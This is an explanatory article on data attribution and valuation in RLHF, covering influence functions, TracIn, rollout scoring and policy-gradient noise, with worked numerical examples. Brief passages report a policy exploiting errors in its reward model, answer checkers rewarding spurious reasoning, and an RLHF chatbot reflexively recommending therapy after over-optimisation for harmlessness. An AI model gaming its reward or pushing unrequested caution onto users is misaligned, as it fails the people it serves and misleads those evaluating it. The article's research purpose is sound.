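# Data attribution and valuation in reinforcement learning from human feedback

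## What counts as data in RLHF, and what does it mean to attribute a model to it?

Data attribution estimates how much a given piece of training data changed a given behaviour of the trained model. Data valuation uses such estimates to assign a worth to each piece or source of data, usually its share in the model's measured performance. Researchers developed both for models that learn from a fixed set of examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, by having people compare its responses and then making the kind they prefer more likely. The data in RLHF isn't a fixed set, because people supply only part of it and the model generates the rest while it is learning.

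The data that the model generates itself causes most of the difficulty. If one response is deleted from the early part of an RLHF run, the next update produces a slightly different model, which then generates different responses to learn from. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a circular dependency between data and model. It breaks the assumption behind older attribution methods that deleting one example from a dataset leaves the others unchanged.

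### A chatbot trained to be harmless

Suppose a developer wants its chatbot to be harmless, and a user asks it for a plan to rob a bank. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. The developer starts with a pretrained model, which can continue any text but hasn't been trained specifically to handle such a request. Contractors, known as labelers, write the responses they would like to see, which in this case might be a polite refusal with a reason. These responses are called demonstrations, and the developer fine-tunes the model to imitate them. OpenAI's team used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

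Comparisons come next. A labeler reads a prompt with two responses from the model and marks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the label together make a preference pair. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected the harmlessness pairs upside down. They asked crowdworkers to "red-team" the model, which means trying to provoke harmful responses, and to choose the *more harmful* of two responses at every turn. The worker who asks about the bank therefore picks the response with the plan in it, and the refusal becomes the better response for training. The team's first dataset held 42,000 comparisons of this sort and 44,000 for helpfulness. (They had no demonstration stage. They started from a model that behaves much as if it had just read some sample dialogues.)

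The developer then trains a reward model on the pairs. The model takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a score, and training raises the scores of preferred responses and lowers those of rejected ones. The gap between two responses' scores gives the predicted probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring one. A gap of 1 corresponds to 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 to 88 per cent.

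Reinforcement learning begins only at this stage, and its vocabulary comes from robotics and games. The language model in training is the *policy*, a probability distribution over responses, which might put 70 per cent on refusing the bank request and 30 per cent on helping in some form. A *rollout* is one response sampled from the policy. The *reward* is the score it gets, here from the reward model. The *return* is the total reward of the rollout. When a program learns to land a simulated spacecraft, rewards can arrive at every moment and the return adds them up. In Ouyang and colleagues' setup, the policy generates one response to each prompt and gets one score, so the return differs from the reward only by a penalty, added up word by word, for drifting away from the model that came out of the demonstration stage.

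The *advantage* of a response estimates how much better it did than the policy's average. If responses to the bank request typically score 1.0, a refusal that scores 1.8 has an advantage of 0.8, and training makes it more likely. A curt refusal that scores 0.4 has an advantage of −0.6, and training makes it less likely, even though the user got no plan. Training can therefore make a response with a respectable score less likely if the policy usually does better on that prompt.

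Each training round samples a batch of rollouts, scores them, and updates the policy on them. The update commonly uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each round moves the policy. The updated policy then generates the next batch.

A *verifiable reward* comes from a program rather than from people's preferences. For a mathematics problem, the program can compare the final answer with the known solution and return 1 or 0. Sampling and updating work the same way as with a reward model, so many methods of scoring rollouts apply to both. But a reward model is trained on preference pairs, and deleting one may change the reward for a later response. The reward model can also be wrong in ways the policy exploits. Bai and colleagues trained separate reward models on two halves of their comparisons, then trained policies against one and scored them with the other. The two models'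 scores agreed until roughly 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. An answer checker isn't trained on preference pairs, but it rewards a correct answer however bad the reasoning was. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses attribution to filter out such spurious reasoning.

### Four things that can receive a score

An attribution method has to attach its number, the influence score, to something. In RLHF there are four candidates.

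| Unit | Who or what produces it | Does it exist before reinforcement learning starts? | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Usually a labeler | Yes | Imitation stage |
| Preference pair | A model generates the responses, usually a person adds the label | Yes, unless collection continues between runs | Reward model |
| Prompt | Users, labelers or another language model | Yes | Starting point for sampling |
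| Rollout | The policy itself | No | Policy update of its own round |

Real datasets don't always fit the table's categories. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, used the preferred responses from Anthropic's pairs as demonstrations, so a model wrote the demonstrations and a person only chose them. Preference labels can also come from AI. *Constitutional AI* (2022) uses human labels for helpfulness and AI feedback for harmlessness. OpenAI's reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts that customers had submitted, with no human labels. Bai and colleagues combined 137,000 prompts from their comparison data with 369,000 that a language model generated after seeing about ten human examples at a time.

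Whether a preference pair exists "before training" also depends on the data collection schedule. The Anthropic team put newly trained policies in front of crowdworkers roughly once a week and added the resulting comparisons to the dataset. Later pairs therefore contain responses from policies that earlier pairs helped to shape. Like rollouts, these responses would have been different if earlier data had been removed.

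The units also depend on one another. Anthropic's procedure reuses the prompts from the comparisons in reinforcement learning, so the crowdworker's message about the bank enters training twice, in a preference pair and as a starting point for rollouts. Demonstrations affect even more of the training. Ouyang and colleagues started both the policy and the reward model from a model trained on demonstrations, and penalised the policy for drifting from that model. They also drew most of their comparison responses from models trained this way, and shifted the reward scale so that demonstrations scored zero on average. Removing a demonstration completely would require redoing all of these steps. Li and colleagues compute a separate score for each stage using that stage's own training objective, which makes the calculation manageable but leaves out these effects across stages.

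Attribution also requires choosing how large a unit of data to score. OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine responses at once, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per ranking. These pairs overlap so heavily that the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them together as separate examples, so the team treated each ranking as one training item instead. Removing a single pair out of 36 would presumably change little, since the other 35 carry much the same information. A near-zero score for each pair would therefore not show that the ranking was worthless. The same choice arises with rollouts. Hu and colleagues score single time steps in control tasks and whole prompt-and-response pairs in RLHF. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) score a smaller unit, one use of a sample in one minibatch, which is the small batch used for a single parameter update.

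### What would the model be like without it?

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes attribution in counterfactual terms, as how a model's prediction would change if a particular training example were altered or removed. The direct method is to remove the example, retrain the model and measure the difference, which is called the leave-one-out effect. Doing this for every example usually takes too much computation, so most methods estimate the effect. Influence functions estimate it from gradients and the curvature of the training loss. TracIn adds up, over training steps, how well the example's gradient aligns with the gradient for the prediction being explained. In what follows, a positive score always means that the example helped.

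Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, argues that the question still has no definite answer until we specify the unit, the quantity to measure, and what happens to later data after the removal. On this view, papers that seem to disagree about an estimate's quality are often estimating different things.

The target function is the quantity to measure. For the chatbot it might be the probability of refusing the bank request, or the average reward on a set of held-out prompts. The value of an item, or of a whole dataset, depends on this choice. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly for helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa, so a pair that rewards refusal may well be good data for one target and bad data for the other. Li and colleagues trained language models of up to 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's general-purpose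 preference data. On average, performance on a machine-ethics benchmark improved by 31 per cent, while stereotypical bias rose by 150 per cent and truthfulness fell by 25 per cent.

A target can also measure the wrong stage of the pipeline. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) scores preference pairs by their effect on the reward model's validation loss, which is its error on a small set of trusted comparisons. Li and colleagues likewise use the reward model as a stand-in when the policy comes from PPO, on the grounds that they cannot attribute the language model directly. A good score then means that the pair helped the reward model, and concluding that it also helped the chatbot requires a further assumption.

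The remaining choice is how to treat the data collected after the item. One option is *replay*, which cancels the item's effect on learning and trains the altered model on exactly the data that the original run produced. The other is to let the altered model collect new data from that point on. The two are equivalent with a fixed dataset but not in reinforcement learning. A small calculation with Rege's update rule for a two-action learner gives an idea of the difference.

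Suppose the policy has only two responses to the bank request, declining and complying, at 50 per cent each. Declining always earns 1 and complying earns 0. The rule raises the log-odds of the sampled response (the logarithm of its probability divided by the alternative's) by a step size, here 0.5, times the reward, divided by the probability the policy gave that response. In round one the policy samples a refusal and moves to 73 per cent refusals. In round two it samples another and moves to 84 per cent. Now cancel the first update:

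- If the second refusal stays in the data, the policy ends at 73 per cent, and the first rollout was worth 11 percentage points.
- If the policy samples afresh in round two, it does so from 50 per cent. Half the time it complies, earns nothing and does not change. On average it ends at about 62 per cent, against 81 per cent for runs that kept the first update and also sampled round two afresh. The first rollout was worth nearly 20 points.

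The rollout and the target are the same in both cases. Rege also constructs an example in which the two answers have opposite signs, so the same item looks helpful under one reading and harmful under the other. Hu and colleagues avoid the choice by considering effects only up to the end of the round in which the policy generated the rollout, when no later data exist yet. They concede that the resulting score has no clear counterfactual interpretation.

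Two training runs on the same dataset can produce different models because the initial parameters and the order of the batches vary randomly. "The model without this item" is therefore a distribution of possible models. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) aim to predict that distribution, and they find examples that change it drastically without necessarily changing its average. A method that compares averages would give an example a score near zero if removing it left the average almost unchanged.

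### What people want the scores for

The most practical use is finding bad labels. Human annotators examined 100 preference pairs that Min and colleagues' scores had flagged in the helpfulness half of Anthropic's data, and judged 47 of them mislabelled. But Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63 per cent of the time on a sample of about 320 comparisons, so reviewers would also dispute many labels that no method flagged.

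Filtering rollouts applies the same idea to data that nobody labelled. Hu and colleagues drop rollouts with negative scores before each update, including when they train a language model to be less toxic. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) also values individual rollouts, using their estimated effect on a validation objective.

Paying data suppliers according to what their data contributed is still mostly a prospect. Liu and colleagues list data valuation among the established applications of attribution in supervised learning, but that falls well short of a payment scheme for preference labels. Anthropic's crowdworkers earned a rate per task or per hour that did not depend on how their comparisons affected the model.

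Another purpose of attribution is to explain a behaviour. At one stage, Anthropic's RLHF policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. They also suspected their data collection, because workers always picked the more harmful response and the conversations therefore contained few examples of a *sophisticated* reply to a harmful request. This explanation is plausible, and they reached it by looking at score distributions and considering how they had gathered the data. Attribution is meant to identify the particular pairs or rollouts without which the therapy advice would not have appeared.

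Attribution results can easily mislead. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour with a known cause in a small language model and tested whether attribution could recover the training data responsible. Ranking training steps by gradient size, which ignores the behaviour, scored more than four times chance. On two of three training runs, it matched or beat the best method that took the behaviour into account.

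## How do attribution methods work when a model learns from fixed labelled examples?

Attribution methods for RLHF mostly adapt techniques from supervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed list of labelled examples, such as emails marked as spam or not spam. The *loss* measures how wrong the model is on one example. For a language model, it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average loss.

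Measuring the leave-one-out effect of every email on a list of 50,000 would require training the model 50,000 times. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that exact measurement can be provably hard in the worst case. The estimates below all use the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases.

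### Changing the weight of one example

Influence functions come from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to neural networks. The method changes an example's weight in the average loss by a tiny amount, instead of deleting the example, and calculates how far the best parameters move.

Let θ be the parameters, ℓ(z, θ) the loss on example z, and R(θ) the average loss over all n examples. Training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise R. Giving z a little extra weight ε changes the objective to R(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ). Since z already has a weight of 1/n in the average, setting ε to −1/n deletes it.

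The best parameters shift by some unknown amount Δ. At the new minimum the gradient must be zero:

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

If the shift is small, a straight line approximates each gradient well:

∇R(θ̂) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ̂) + [H + ε ∇²ℓ(z, θ̂)] Δ ≈ 0

Here H is the curvature matrix of the average loss, also known as the Hessian. It holds the rate at which each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter changes. Two terms now drop out. ∇R(θ̂) is zero because θ̂ was a minimum, and ε ∇²ℓ(z, θ̂) Δ is negligible because it multiplies two tiny quantities. Solving for the shift gives

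Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

With ε = −1/n, the parameters move by (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂) when z is gone. The last step converts this shift into a change in the target function f, again along a straight line:

influence score = (1/n) ∇f(θ̂) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

If f is a validation loss, a positive score means the loss would rise without z, so z helped. If f is a quantity that should be high, such as the probability of refusing a harmful request, a positive score means z hurt.

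The inverse curvature matrix, H⁻¹, accounts for how much the other examples limit z's effect on the parameters. Moving the parameters in a direction of high curvature would greatly increase the loss on the other examples, so z can't have moved them far that way. In a direction of low curvature, that loss changes little, and one example can move the parameters a long way. Koh and Liang tested how much this matters on a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left H⁻¹ out, every training image of a 7 looked helpful for recognising a test image of a 7, and every 1 looked harmful. The full score showed that many of the 7s were harmful too.

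### Removing 10 from 1, 2, 3 and 10

A simple example is a model with one parameter, θ, fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. If the loss on a number x is ½(x − θ)², the best estimate is the mean, 4. Removing the 10 lowers the mean to 2, so its true leave-one-out effect on the estimate is −2.

The influence function uses the gradient of the loss on 10, which is θ − x = 4 − 10 = −6, and the curvature, which is 1. Dividing the gradient by the curvature and by the number of examples, four, gives an estimate of −1.5. This has the right sign but is a quarter too small in magnitude.

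The error comes from the term that the derivation dropped. Each of the four numbers contributes a quarter of the curvature, so deleting the 10 reduces the curvature to 0.75. Dividing −1.5 by 0.75 gives exactly −2. This correction is exact here only because the loss is quadratic. An infinitesimal reweighting doesn't account for the reduction because it changes the curvature by only an infinitesimal amount.

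For a mean of n numbers, the estimate is always too small by a fraction 1/n, which hardly matters when n is 50,000. The error is also small for larger models, as long as no single example supplies much of the curvature in any direction. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) notes that TRAK, a fast variant of the influence function, omits the equivalent correction, which had little effect on its scores.

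A curved target function adds its own error. Suppose the target is the loss on a held-out number 2. Removing the 10 lowers this loss from 2 to 0, a change of −2. The target's gradient at θ = 4 is 2, and multiplying it by the estimated shift of −1.5 gives an estimated change of −3. The approximation therefore overstates the effect on the held-out loss, even though it understated the effect on the mean.

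### What has to be true, and what happens when it isn't

The derivation changes only the weight of z and keeps the other examples fixed. This is reasonable for a list of emails but not for rollouts, which a changed policy would have sampled differently. The derivation also requires that training has reached a minimum, so that ∇R(θ̂) is zero, and that H has an inverse. Koh and Liang guarantee the inverse by assuming that the average loss is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction.

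Neural networks usually violate the last two assumptions. Developers often stop training early, and large networks have directions in which the loss is flat or curves downwards. The standard remedy is *damping*, which adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction so that the matrix can be inverted. However, Deng and colleagues cite evidence that the scores are sensitive to λ, and a ground truth for tuning it is rarely available.

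Koh and Liang checked their estimates against retraining. For a linear classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted changes in test loss closely matched the actual changes for the 500 most influential examples. For a convolutional network that hadn't converged after 500,000 steps, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples when they used damping. This is encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 parameters, and they retrained it from its existing parameters, which excludes the variation from a new random start.

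The influence function failed in a test with the hinge loss, which is zero for examples that the model classifies correctly by a wide enough margin and rises in a straight line for the rest. The second derivative of this loss does not depend on how close an example is to the kink where the rise begins, and the influence function greatly overestimated the effects. Calculating the scores with a slightly smoothed version of the loss raised their correlation with the results of retraining to 0.95, even though the model had been trained on the original loss.

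Influence functions can also help diagnose a model's errors when its parameters don't reveal the cause. Koh and Liang trained a classifier on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict which would be readmitted to hospital. Before training, they deleted 20 of the 21 children who had not been readmitted, leaving four children, three of them readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. Its parameters did not make the cause obvious, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a patient as a child. When they computed influence scores for one misclassified child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The child who had not been readmitted had a strongly positive score, and the other three had strongly negative ones.

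According to Deng and colleagues, later work found that the scores for deep networks depend on model size and training settings. Bae and colleagues (2022) argued that in practice the scores track a variant of the leave-one-out effect rather than the effect itself. In this variant, the altered model has to keep its predictions close to the original's.

### Adding up the steps that used an example

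*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which follows the target through training and credits each example with the changes in the target when the model trained on it. TracIn doesn't require a curvature matrix, and the model doesn't have to be at a minimum of the training loss.

Suppose that step t uses only example z. Gradient descent moves the parameters against the gradient by a distance that depends on the learning rate ηₜ:

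θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ ∇ℓ(z, θₜ)

A first-order Taylor expansion, which is again a straight-line approximation, gives the drop in the target over this step:

f(θₜ) − f(θₜ₊₁) ≈ ∇f(θₜ) · (θₜ − θₜ₊₁) = ηₜ ∇f(θₜ) · ∇ℓ(z, θₜ)

TracIn sums the right-hand side over all steps that used z. If f is a validation loss, the score is positive when the changes that reduced the loss on z also tended to reduce the validation loss. Ordinary training averages gradients over a batch of examples at each step, so each example's score counts only its share of the step.

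Before the approximation, the credits for single-example steps add up exactly to the total change in the target, because each step starts where the previous one ended. This is convenient for dividing a model's performance among its examples. Storing the gradients for every step would take a lot of space, so Pruthi and colleagues use a few saved checkpoints and only some of the network's layers.

But TracIn's score isn't a leave-one-out effect, and we can see why by training on the four numbers one at a time. The estimate starts at 0, and a learning rate of 0.5 moves it halfway to each number. The target here is the estimate itself, and upward pushes count as positive.

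If the 10 comes first, the estimate rises to 5, then moves to 3, 2.5 and 2.75 as the model trains on 1, 2 and 3. TracIn credits the 10 with the initial increase of 5. The later steps undo most of that increase, so training without the 10 ends at 2.125, only 0.625 lower. TracIn therefore overstates the 10's effect on the final estimate eightfold. If the 10 comes last, the estimate rises from 2.125 to about 6.06, and TracIn's credit of 3.94 is exactly how much lower the estimate would be without the 10.

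### Carrying the change through later steps

A year before TracIn, Hara and colleagues (2019) had also followed training step by step, but they estimated a true deletion. Deng and colleagues set out the method, known as SGD-influence, as a recursion. Let δₜ be the difference between the parameters without z and the parameters with it. Leaving z out of its batch B at step s creates a first difference, the part of the update that no longer happens:

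δₛ₊₁ = (ηₛ / |B|) ∇ℓ(z, θₛ)

After that, both models train on the same batches, but their gradients differ because their parameters do. The curvature Hₜ of the batch gives the approximate difference between the gradients, so each step transforms δ as follows (I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged):

δₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηₜ Hₜ) δₜ

Multiplying the initial difference by all these factors gives the difference at the end of training. In the example, the curvature is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, so each later step halves the difference. Skipping the 10 at the start creates a difference of −5, which the three later steps shrink to −0.625, the exact answer. If an example appears in several passes through the data, the method adds up the effects of each appearance.

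This calculation does not require inverting a matrix or assuming that training reached a minimum of the loss. Its result depends on the order of the data, as the true effect does. It holds the later batches fixed, which corresponds to the replay version of a removal. This is the only version for fixed labelled examples, because the later data does not depend on the model.

Hara and colleagues avoid computing a separate δ for every example, which would be slow, by working backwards from the gradient of the target at the end of training. At each step, they take the dot product of this vector with the gradient of each example used in that step, then multiply the vector by I − ηₜHₜ and move back one step. One backward pass scores every example, but it requires the batches, learning rates and parameters from the whole run, and each new target needs another pass.

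In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang and colleagues (2025) compute a *data value embedding* for each example, which is essentially the difference δ that the example has caused by the end of training. The embedding can be reused for any target, so each score takes only a single dot product. They make this practical by approximating the curvature with products of gradients and compressing what they store.

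Bae and colleagues (2024) took a middle course with SOURCE. They divide training into a few long segments and assume that gradients and curvature stay roughly constant within each. Over K steps with learning rate η, an example's gradient in a direction with curvature h then counts with the factor

(1 − e^(−ηKh)) / h

This formula links the methods. When training is short or the direction is nearly flat, it comes to about ηK, and the score is a sum of gradient dot products, as in TracIn. When training is long, it approaches 1/h, the inverse curvature used by the influence function. If ηK = 10 and the curvature is 1, the factor is almost exactly 1, so the influence function is accurate. If the curvature is 0.01, the factor is about 9.5, but the influence function would use 100. The example would move the parameters that far only if training continued much longer. Damping limits this error more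 crudely. With λ = 0.1, the influence function would use about 9 instead of 100.

TracIn, like the path-following methods, is derived for plain gradient descent, but developers mostly train language models with optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient for each parameter. Deng and colleagues list compatibility with these optimizers as an open problem in the field.

### Handling billions of parameters

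A curvature matrix has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that means about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. Koh and Liang needed only the matrix's inverse multiplied by the target's gradient. They approximated this product without forming the matrix, by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the curvature of randomly sampled examples. Each multiplication takes about as long as computing a gradient.

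For language models, researchers more often replace the curvature matrix with a simpler one. They commonly build the replacement from products of gradients, which rules out negative curvature, and ignore interactions between layers. A method called K-FAC then approximates each layer's matrix using two smaller ones. In a simple layer, the gradient of the weights on one example is the outer product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. K-FAC averages the products of inputs and the products of output gradients separately, as if inputs and output gradients were independent. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have about 280 trillion entries. K-FAC needs only two matrices of 16.8 million entries each. The independence assumption isn't strictly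 true, and a refinement called EK-FAC corrects part of the resulting error with similar computing requirements.

The gradients of individual examples are the other bottleneck. A score compares the target's gradient with the gradient of every training example, and each gradient has one entry per model parameter. *Random projection* shortens the gradients by multiplying each one by a random matrix with far fewer rows than columns, which roughly preserves the dot products between them. In its largest language-model experiment, TRAK shortened gradients from 300 million entries to 4,000, which left a matrix small enough to invert directly. Preserving dot products doesn't fully guarantee accurate results after this inversion, because the curvature matrix can mix directions that the projection kept with ones it discarded. LoGra, a later method, projects each layer's inputs and output gradients before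 combining them, which takes much less computation than projecting the finished gradient.

Another method, the *ghost dot-product*, computes the dot product of two gradients exactly without forming the gradients. Suppose a small layer has inputs (1, 2) and (3, 1) for two examples, with output gradients (1, −1) and (2, 1). The dot product of the inputs is 5 and that of the output gradients is 1, and multiplying these gives 5. The full gradients, (1, −1, 2, −2) and (6, 3, 2, 1), also have a dot product of 5. In the layer with 16.8 million weights, the method replaces one dot product of vectors of that length with two dot products of vectors of length 4,096. For text, the calculation sums over pairs of tokens, so it reduces the computation less for long passages. The input vectors and output gradients are already in memory during training, so scoring examples at that point adds little work.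 But the target then has to be known in advance, so this approach can't explain an unexpected response from the finished model.

Other shortcuts include computing scores for only part of the network, searching only the training texts that share words with the target, and using a smaller model's scores to choose data for a larger one. For example, DsDm, a data selection method, used scores from a model with 125 million parameters to select training data for models with up to 1.3 billion.

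### Checking scores against retraining

Because the scores rely on so many approximations, they need to be tested against real removals. Removing examples one at a time is a poor test for a large model, because each effect is small and random variation between training runs can hide it. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) therefore tests the removal of groups of examples. The idea comes from the *datamodels* of Ilyas and colleagues (2022), who trained many models on random subsets of the data and fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's output from the examples it trained on.

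To measure the linear datamodeling score (LDS), researchers train models on random subsets of the training data, each containing, for instance, half of the examples. They often train several models per subset to average out random variation, and they record the target function's value for each model. The attribution method predicts the effect of leaving examples out of a subset by adding up their scores. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects across the subsets, usually averaged over many targets. It is 1 if the method ranks the effects in exactly the right order and about 0 if its ranking is no better than chance.

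The table shows the whole test for the four numbers, with two numbers removed in each row. The influence function estimates that deleting 1, 2, 3 or 10 would change the mean by 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or −1.5, respectively.

| Removed | Predicted change in the mean | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 10 | −1.25 | −2.5 |
| 2 and 10 | −1 | −2 |
| 1 and 10 | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 2 |
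| 1 and 2 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

The predictions are in the correct order, so the LDS is 1, even though each prediction is half the size it should be. A developer needs only the order to drop the worst tenth of a dataset, but paying suppliers in proportion to their scores also requires accurate sizes, which a high LDS doesn't guarantee.

Adding up scores also assumes that examples don't interact. If a dataset contains two copies of the same email, deleting one may change nothing even though deleting both changes a lot, and the sum of their near-zero scores can't predict that. The Shapley value accounts for such overlaps by averaging an example's contribution over many subsets, which usually requires much more training.

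Methods for large models have converged on a common approach, which Deng and colleagues describe as gradient projection combined with an approximate curvature matrix. They consider it unclear whether the resulting scores still approximate leave-one-out effects. They also find that TracIn and related methods, which are popular because they require little compute and are easy to implement, often perform worse than other methods in quantitative tests.

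Good scores on such tests don't guarantee that a method is useful in practice. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods for language models on selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts to their sources. No method was best at all three tasks, and simpler baselines were sometimes a reasonable alternative. The results also depended on each task's evaluation setup, even though all the training data were fixed in advance.

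## Why is a reinforcement learning objective harder to attribute than cross-entropy?

Demonstrations and rollouts both change a policy through the gradient of a response's log-probability. Let π_θ(y | x) be the probability that a policy with parameters θ gives to response y after prompt x. For a labeler's demonstration y*, the cross-entropy loss is −log π_θ(y* | x), and gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction

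∇ log π_θ(y* | x)

An attribution method can compute this exactly at any checkpoint, since it needs only the model and the text of the demonstration.

In reinforcement learning, the goal is to raise the expected return, J(θ), which weights the return R(y) of each possible response by its probability:

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) R(y)

No computer can sum over every possible response, but there is a way round this. The gradient of log π is ∇π / π, so we can replace ∇π with π ∇ log π. The gradient of J then becomes an average over responses that the policy itself would produce:

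∇J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) R(y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x) = E[R(y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x)]

This is the *policy gradient*, which training programs estimate by averaging over sampled responses. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the policy-gradient chapter of an online course, derives the same formula for control tasks, where the outcome also depends on how the environment reacts. The environment's behaviour doesn't depend on θ, so it drops out of the gradient.

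*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, describes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with one formula, in which a coefficient multiplies each token's log-probability gradient. In supervised fine-tuning, the coefficient is always 1. In PPO and GRPO, it depends on the reward, and the responses are sampled from the policy instead of taken from a dataset. Because of these two differences, most of the assumptions behind supervised attribution no longer hold.

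### One prompt with two possible responses

Suppose the policy can give only two responses to a prompt, a good one with probability 0.1 and a bad one with probability 0.9. Its only parameter is the log-odds (logit) of the good response. The good response has a return of 1 and the bad one has a return of 0, so the expected return is 0.1.

For this policy, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the logit is 0.9 for the good response and −0.1 for the bad one. If a labeler supplies the good response as a demonstration, a gradient step on the cross-entropy loss raises the logit by 0.9 times the learning rate. Recomputing the gradient at the same parameters gives the same value.

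The true policy gradient is 0.1 × 1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 × (−0.1) = 0.09. A single sample's gradient is 0 nine times out of ten, when the policy produces the bad response, and 0.9 otherwise. Its standard deviation is 0.27, three times the true gradient. The standard error of an average falls only with the square root of the number of samples, so reducing it to a tenth of the true gradient would take about 900 samples.

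Subtracting a constant, called a *baseline*, from every return can reduce the noise. It doesn't change the expected gradient, because the probabilities of all responses always add up to 1, which makes the average of ∇ log π zero. According to OpenAI, the most common choice is the policy's average return. In this example the average is 0.1, so subtracting it turns the returns into advantages of 0.9 and −0.1. The standard deviation of the gradient estimate falls to 0.24.

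| Baseline | Gradient from a good sample | Gradient from a bad sample | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

The noise disappears completely in the last row only because this policy has just two responses. All three baselines give the same expected update, but they divide the credit for it differently. The bad response gets none in the first row and as much as the good response in the last. This is a problem for attribution because a rollout's gradient depends partly on the baseline, which has no effect on the objective. Cross-entropy doesn't have this problem, since adding a constant to the loss leaves every example's gradient unchanged.

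The noise also affects the target. Most influence scores multiply a sample's gradient by the target's gradient, and if the target is expected return, we have to estimate that gradient from samples too. With eight samples and no baseline, there is a 43 per cent chance that all eight are bad. The estimated target gradient is then zero, and so is every influence score.

Larger samples help, but they take a lot of computing time. In *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) timed both parts of a training step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write up to 8,192 tokens per response. Sampling a batch of responses took 320 seconds on average, and computing the gradients took 36. An exact method would have to sample new responses to score a prompt at a new checkpoint, so they look for a way to score prompts without doing this.

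### An estimated advantage

Developers don't know the policy's average return on a real prompt, so PPO usually trains a second network, the *value function*, to predict it, and calculates advantages from the difference between actual and predicted returns. *DeepSeekMath* notes that this network is typically about as large as the policy. The value function is also hard to train for language models, because it has to make a prediction at every token while the reward model usually scores only the last one.

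An error in the value function's prediction can reverse the direction of a sample's gradient. The refusal that scored 1.8 in the bank example has a true advantage of 0.8. If the value function predicts an average score of 2.0 instead of 1.0, the estimated advantage becomes −0.2, and training makes the refusal less likely. With cross-entropy, training on a demonstration always makes it more likely, even if it is badly written and teaches the wrong thing.

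Hu and colleagues found such errors in FrozenLake, a game in which a program learns to cross a grid. They estimated the true advantages by playing many further episodes from the same position after the same move. Many of the most harmful records, those with the most negative influence scores, had an advantage of the wrong sign, and the errors were large. Some of the moves in these records were good, so a negative score can result from a fault in the value function rather than in the rollout. A developer who deletes such rollouts may discard good behaviour that only needed a better advantage estimate.

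The value function learns from rollouts as well. Deleting one changes its later predictions, and with them the advantages of other rollouts.

Even an accurate advantage doesn't show which parts of a response contributed to it. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the basic form of GRPO gives every token the same advantage. If a solution contains two arithmetic mistakes that cancel out, an answer checker gives it a reward of 1. If that reward is above the average for the prompt, training makes both mistakes more likely. In cross-entropy, by contrast, each position has its own label, the next token in the demonstration.

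*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version in which a separate reward model scores each reasoning step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised rewards from that point on. This credits individual steps more precisely but makes the scores depend on another trained model.

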